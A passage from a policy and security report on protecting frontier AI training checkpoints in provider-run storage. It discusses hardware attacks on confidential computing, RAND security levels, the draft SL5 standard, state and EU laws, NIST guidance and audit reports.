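Attestation depends on secret signing keys inside the processor. An attacker who extracts one can sign false reports that the lab's key service can't distinguish from real ones. In October 2025, researchers showed that this was possible with cheap equipment.

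Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a roughly $50 device placed between the processor and its memory to bypass Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, did something similar for under $1,000 on newer servers, which use DDR5 memory. Both attacks work because these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time. An attacker who observes the memory traffic can look for repeated patterns, which the TEE.fail team used to recover signing keys from up-to-date machines.

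TEE.fail also showed that forged reports from the main processor undermine NVIDIA's protection, because a GPU job could appear to be running in a protected environment when it wasn't. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues notes that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the main processor's protected environment and aren't controlled by the GPU itself. It also notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

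Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA said that physical security in the data centre, together with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk to its GPUs. These answers are reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider's building and worries about hackers. They help much less when a lab also wants to exclude the provider, because the provider's employees control the doors, the cameras and the maintenance schedule. Its technicians also have an ordinary reason to take a server out of its rack and replace its memory.

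A forger may not need one of the lab's servers. If the key service accepts a valid report from any genuine processor of the right model, a signing key taken from a machine bought elsewhere could be enough. A lab can prevent this by accepting only the hardware identities of the servers it rents, but the provider has physical access to those servers. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

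Software attacks by the host are easier to fix. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let whoever controls the host interfere with a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD released updates, and a lab can require them by having its key service reject reports from older firmware. But an update can't easily change how a processor encrypts its memory.

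Even with these weaknesses, confidential computing makes theft harder. A storage administrator or a hacker with root access to the host can no longer read the weights directly, and needs either an unpatched flaw or someone with physical access. Giving each server its own key, as suggested earlier, would also limit what someone could take from one opened server, though replacement servers may need other servers' keys.

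The SL5 draft calls for GPUs that do not depend on the host. The GPU would keep its keys in a dedicated secure element, cut off the host's access to GPU memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the data again before restoring that access. Tamper protection would cover the compute cores and memory as well as the secure element, because the weights are readable there. It could also wipe sensitive data when it detects an intrusion.

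A GPU of this kind would still have to stop a hostile host from combining individually permitted operations to copy the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, promising because it excludes the main processor from the trusted parts and checks the order in which the AI chip performs its tasks. They say it is still an open question whether such checks would work for training and whether suitable chips will be available in time. New security features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them has to persuade chip makers to include them during hardware design.

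## What do security standards and laws ask for, and can provider-run storage meet them?

Provider-run storage can probably meet SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, if the lab has the hardware to itself and encrypts checkpoints before they leave its servers. SL4 would require a custom arrangement that no provider has publicly demonstrated, and no one can currently meet SL5. The law requires none of these levels. California requires large labs to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU's code of practice is more specific, but neither specifies who may run the storage.

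### RAND's levels, applied to checkpoints

RAND offers its security levels as benchmarks for comparison and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Each level includes everything in the levels below. The rules in these levels apply to copies of the weights, and so to checkpoints, including the optimizer files that contain a more precise copy.

| Level | Measures for stored copies that enter at this level | Effect on provider-run storage |
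|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption of at least 128 bits; limits on who has access; a log of who opened the weights | Ordinary cloud storage qualifies |
| SL2 | Storage on servers only; 256-bit encryption; keys in a key-management system; no unencrypted transfers; a way to block or find stray copies | Ordinary cloud storage can qualify if the lab sets it up carefully |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations; no machines shared with other organisations; no access for third-party services | Excludes shared storage, and storage that decrypts files itself |
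| SL4 | A separate room; a hardware limit on output; confidential computing when available; no third parties in the protected area | Excludes standard cloud services |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; constant supervision of everyone inside; no way to recover a lost key | Excludes any storage that the provider manages remotely |

Even SL2, which forbids sending readable weights over an unencrypted channel, can be hard to meet on some provider-run storage. CoreWeave's shared file system lacks encryption in transit, so a lab that saves unencrypted checkpoints to it does not meet SL2 on a literal reading. Client-side encryption would solve the problem.

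SL2 allows unrecorded copies as long as they have the same protection as recorded ones. The lab must either prevent copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. The provider's automatic snapshots make the search harder.

SL3 limits the number of places that hold weights, but not the number of checkpoints in each place. The roughly 400 checkpoints that probably remained after the Solar Open run would count as one location if they were all on one storage system. A backup or evaluation copy in another data centre would add a location. SL3 also limits how many people can have each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, up to 50 may work with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

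RAND's SL3 rule against third-party access is the hardest for a provider to meet. If the provider's storage system decrypts files for its readers, a third-party service has access to the weights, even when the lab controls the master key. Client-side encryption avoids this, but it may not make shared storage acceptable, because RAND requires encryption at SL1 and still bans shared machines at SL3. A lab could argue that the lower levels allow the provider to hold the keys, so the ban may not have been written with client-side encryption in mind.

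Under SL3, the building's guards must come from the lab or a high-end security company, not from the building's owner. Neoclouds often lease space in buildings owned by others, so a lab should ask who employs the guards.

SL4 requires the weights to stay in a "protected setup" that is physically separate from everything else. The setup can be as small as a single server or as large as a data centre, so it can contain both a training cluster and its checkpoint storage. The lab's hardware needs at least its own room, so dedicated drives in a hall shared with other customers would not be enough.

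RAND suspects that SL4 storage is not feasible with a standard cloud service but may be achievable "through a more boutique service". Its SL4 benchmark also bars third parties from ever entering the protected setup. Both can hold if the provider supplies the room, power and cooling, and the lab's own staff do all the work inside. That would be very different from the managed storage that neoclouds sell today.

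Two rules about keys suit finished models better than checkpoints. At SL4, the key that encrypts the weights should exist only inside the protected hardware that runs the model. Training can't work that way, because when a server fails, its replacement needs the key to load the last checkpoint. At SL5, a lost key must be impossible to recover. This would rule out an offline recovery key, and perhaps splitting a key into shares. A lab could guard against losing a key by keeping two copies of each milestone checkpoint, encrypted with unrelated keys.

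### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore focuses on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

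The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Labs would use it for research, training and running models internally. It can cover several sites, with encrypted links between them. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

The single-facility weight enclaves described earlier are inside this network. A lab may have several, but it has to use encrypted drives to move large amounts of data between them.

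An air gap would make little sense for a company that sells access to a chatbot, but the draft is mainly for a lab close to automating AI research. Such a lab may earn more by using its best models for internal research than by serving customers with them.

All the equipment must be in "Red Zones", rooms built to an adapted version of the US government's standards for handling highly classified information. They have no windows or wireless devices, and shielding stops radio signals from leaving. Staff get one of five clearance levels, and only people with the highest may enter unescorted. Two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a vendor's engineer, needs an escort throughout the visit.

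Only software that the lab has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and the draft prohibits interactive coding there. If a run failed to restart, an engineer could not inspect the checkpoint interactively and would need diagnostic tools that the lab had approved in advance.

The draft has no specific rules for checkpoints or backups. Its rule on key storage covers the secure element in each GPU, but not where a lab should keep the key for a milestone checkpoint that may outlast the GPU. Its integrity rules cover firmware, start-up and program code, but not the stored weights that the code loads. Later versions may fill these gaps, because the full standard will build on existing US government baselines, which include general controls for backups and stored data.

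### Does checkpoint storage have to be inside the enclave?

The draft's other rules imply that the storage a training run saves to must be inside the enclave, although the text never states this. The draft names training as an activity that belongs in an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest putting systems that handle large volumes of data inside, so that their traffic doesn't have to cross the boundary.

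The limit on outbound traffic would be a problem even if storage received only encrypted checkpoints and never the key. A lab might argue that such storage has no direct access to the weights, but saving a 5.67-terabyte checkpoint every 14 minutes would still take an average of 54 gigabits per second. A connection that fast would let a thief take the 16-bit weights of the same model in two minutes.

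The objection is stronger for archives. A lab could carry an encrypted milestone checkpoint out on a drive, which is the draft's preferred method for large transfers. But it is less clear where the drive could go, because protected information must be stored in a Red Zone and the draft doesn't specify whether an encrypted copy still counts as protected once it is separated from its key. Storing the drive in another enclave would be the safe choice.

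RAND's benchmark is stricter than the draft about archives. At SL5, every copy of the weights has to stay in an isolated environment and may leave a completely isolated network only inside a tamper-proof device that can run the model but can't output the weights. No such device existed when RAND proposed it in 2024. Ordinary encrypted drives would therefore satisfy the draft but not the benchmark.

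If the storage is inside the enclave, the provider can't manage it in the usual way. Its administrators couldn't log in from an office, and the storage vendor couldn't monitor or repair the system remotely. Anyone who replaced a drive would need the highest clearance or an escort. The draft, which data-centre operators are helping to develop, does not require the lab to own the building or the drives. But a provider would have to work under the lab's security rules, with far fewer people than it uses now.

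The task force has not settled whether an enclave must have its own rack, room or building. If it must have its own building, the lab would probably need a site to itself. Otherwise, the provider could house other customers in the same building.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This includes the weights in an unreleased model's checkpoints, and it covers a provider's storage administrator whether they count as an internal or an external party.

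SB 53 makes labs describe their protections but sets no minimum. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections in place before they started training a model. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 passed without the requirement. SB 53 does allow the state to fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a specific promise about checkpoint storage would be enforceable. The risk of a fine also gives labs a reason to keep their promises vague. The law firm ZwillGen notes that companies may redact what they publish to protect their cybersecurity, and storage details are an obvious thing to redact.

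The theft of a checkpoint might never trigger a report under SB 53. Labs have to report "critical safety incidents", but according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other parts of the definition could apply if a thief later used the model to cause a catastrophe, but a report at that point would come too late to help contain the theft.

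New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's approach in requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

The EU is more specific. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. Its security measures for unreleased models include:

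- a register of every device and location that stores the model's parameters, which is another name for its weights
- alerts when someone copies the parameters to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption of at least 256 bits in storage and in transit, with the keys in secure hardware
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not retain data
- confidential computing where appropriate

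A signatory may choose other measures that achieve the same goals, but the register is the closest current rules come to addressing the number of copies a training run leaves. To keep the register accurate, a lab would have to know about its provider's snapshots, caches and backups. The code also treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself, reportable within five days, so a theft that harmed nobody could be reportable in Europe but not in California.

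### Labs' own frameworks

Labs' safety frameworks generally set a security goal and leave the storage design to the lab. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. To follow the SL4 recommendation, DeepMind would need storage in a separate, protected setup. Google runs its own cloud, so it can build one without an outside provider.

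The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed general controls such as restricted access, layered defences and independent audits. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, activated in May 2025, came closest to addressing cloud providers because it also applied to models in a partner's environment. As described earlier, it excluded some insiders from the threats it was meant to stop. None of the three documents limited how many checkpoints a lab may keep or specified who may administer the storage.

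### Guidance from NIST

NIST has published voluntary advice that fits stored checkpoints well. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) recommends allowing only indirect access to weights and suggests that developers consider preventing all human access. It also recommends keeping weights apart from training data, though many runs now put both on the same storage system. For stronger protection, in proportion to the risk, it lists encryption, hashes, digital signatures, approval by several people and air-gapped environments. Where several organisations share responsibility, it suggests a written agreement on who does what, but it has no separate rules for storage providers.

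A more detailed set of controls is still at an early stage. NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, was written for computer systems in general, and an overlay adapts it to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes overlays for five uses, including one for AI developers, and lists model weights among the components to protect. On October 20, 2026, the project was renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, following a September 29 executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep their original wording.

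NIST had aimed to publish a first draft overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. A year later, the project's page listed a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline, from January 2026, covers predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications, not the training of frontier models. The overlay for developers was still only a proposal, and the finished overlays will be optional.

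### What a provider's audit shows

Providers often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months, so it is much stronger evidence.

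A good Type 2 report can show that a provider removes the accounts of people who leave, reviews changes to its systems and investigates alarms. It doesn't place the provider on RAND's scale or show who could read a checkpoint. An auditor might confirm that a manager approved every storage administrator, even if each one could open every customer's files. Auditors also test samples of a company's procedures, and may miss configuration faults like those SemiAnalysis found by trying to reach other tenants' data.

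The provider writes the description of the system that the auditor examines, so a lab should read the full report and check:

- whether it covers the storage service the lab will use, in the data centre the lab will use
- whether it leaves out the storage vendor or the owner of the building
- whether it includes the optional criteria on confidentiality, as well as the compulsory ones on security
- which controls it expects customers to operate themselves
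- which tests failed, and what the provider did about them

Similarly, an ISO 27001 certificate shows only that a company has a system for managing security risks, within a scope the company chose.

Part of the problem is that these standards are older than large AI training clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, with the needs of frontier training. It found that they do not sufficiently cover checkpoint integrity or access, and it recommended treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. The analysis assumed a data centre with one owner and one tenant. A neocloud is harder to assess because the lab, the provider and the storage vendor share the work.

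The same study includes SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, a related NIST standard for government contractors. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for the measures in SP 800-171. Its SL4 benchmark calls for those in FedRAMP High, a US government programme for cloud services that is based on SP 800-53. A provider that passes an assessment against SP 800-171 or FedRAMP High has done more than one with only a SOC 2 report, but the lab still has to check how the provider handles checkpoints.

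### The case for provider-run storage

With client-side encryption, a provider can store checkpoints but can't read them. Dedicated hardware keeps other customers off the same machines, and logs sent directly to the lab show who has used the system. A second copy elsewhere protects against deletion, which encryption can't prevent. On this view, the lab needs exclusive control only of the keys, which are small enough to keep in a few well-guarded devices.

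A lab that ran its own storage would still face insider risk, because its own administrators would replace the provider's. It might also run the storage less well than a large provider, which has experienced guards, spare parts and staff on duty at night. RAND advises organisations at the lower security levels to use established security products, since home-made ones are more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix old ones. Most labs already rent their GPUs, so moving only the storage to another building would mean sending every checkpoint over a long network link.

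Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop any attacker. If they are right, dedicated storage with client-side encryption could be enough even for frontier models.

### The case for storage under the lab's control

Opponents of provider hosting can reply that the key and the unencrypted weights are still in the rented servers' memory during every save, and that confidential computing does not yet protect either from a technician who opens a server.

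RAND also requires two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer has to hold even if all the others fail. On a GPU cloud, the provider may control the doors, the management network, the system that boots the servers and the storage, so someone who took over the provider's administration could defeat several of these layers at once. Encryption with keys that only the lab holds is a separate layer, and a lab that relies on a provider for everything else may have few other independent layers.

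Logs are also less useful against a state than against an ordinary thief. They help a lab find out what happened and punish the person responsible, but the lab can't use them to get the weights back, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to fear a lawsuit. RAND's experts at the other extreme held that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If so, even a lab's own storage would only make an attack somewhat harder.

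Both sides can be right about different levels of threat. Against criminals and a single dishonest employee, client-side encryption on dedicated hardware removes most of the risk a provider could add. Against states, control over people and buildings matters as much as control over encryption keys. A lab can have that control without owning the drives if its contract lets it decide who enters the room, who has an account and what software runs.

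### How the four arrangements compare

The ratings below apply RAND's benchmarks and the draft SL5 standard to the four storage arrangements described at the start. They are judgements, since no lab or provider has published an assessment of this kind. They cover only stored copies, but a lab that trains on rented GPUs also has to protect the weights in those servers.

| Arrangement | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
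|---|---|---|---|
| Shared provider-run storage | No: other organisations use the same machines (high confidence, or medium if the lab encrypts first) | No: the lab has no separate room (high) | No (high) |
| Dedicated provider-run storage | Possible, if the lab encrypts first and checks the provider's staff and guards (medium) | Unlikely: the provider's administrators are third parties inside the protected area (medium) | No: an isolated network rules out remote management (high) |
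| Lab-run storage on rented hardware | Yes, if no other customer uses the machines and the building is well guarded (medium) | Possible in a separate room that the provider's staff can't enter alone (low) | Not today; later only in a building designed for it (low) |
| Lab-owned storage | Yes, if the lab runs it well (high) | Possible, with a large security team and hardware limits on output (medium) | Not today, but the most likely to get there (medium) |

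The SL5 column reflects wide agreement that nobody has reached that level. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practices at frontier labs fall short of SL5 and that, without a change of course, AI will probably be automating AI research before SL5 is in place. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it sooner.

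The SL4 ratings are the least certain because they depend on what a provider would agree to. A neocloud that badly wanted a frontier lab's business might build a separate room, let the lab choose the guards and let it run the storage entirely by itself. Such terms would probably be expensive, since even OpenAI has to pay extra for stricter security under its contract with CoreWeave.

A lab that owns its drives could still fall short of SL3 if it keeps them in a rented hall, relies on the landlord's guards and lets the vendor log in remotely. A careful lab using a provider's dedicated system could meet SL3.
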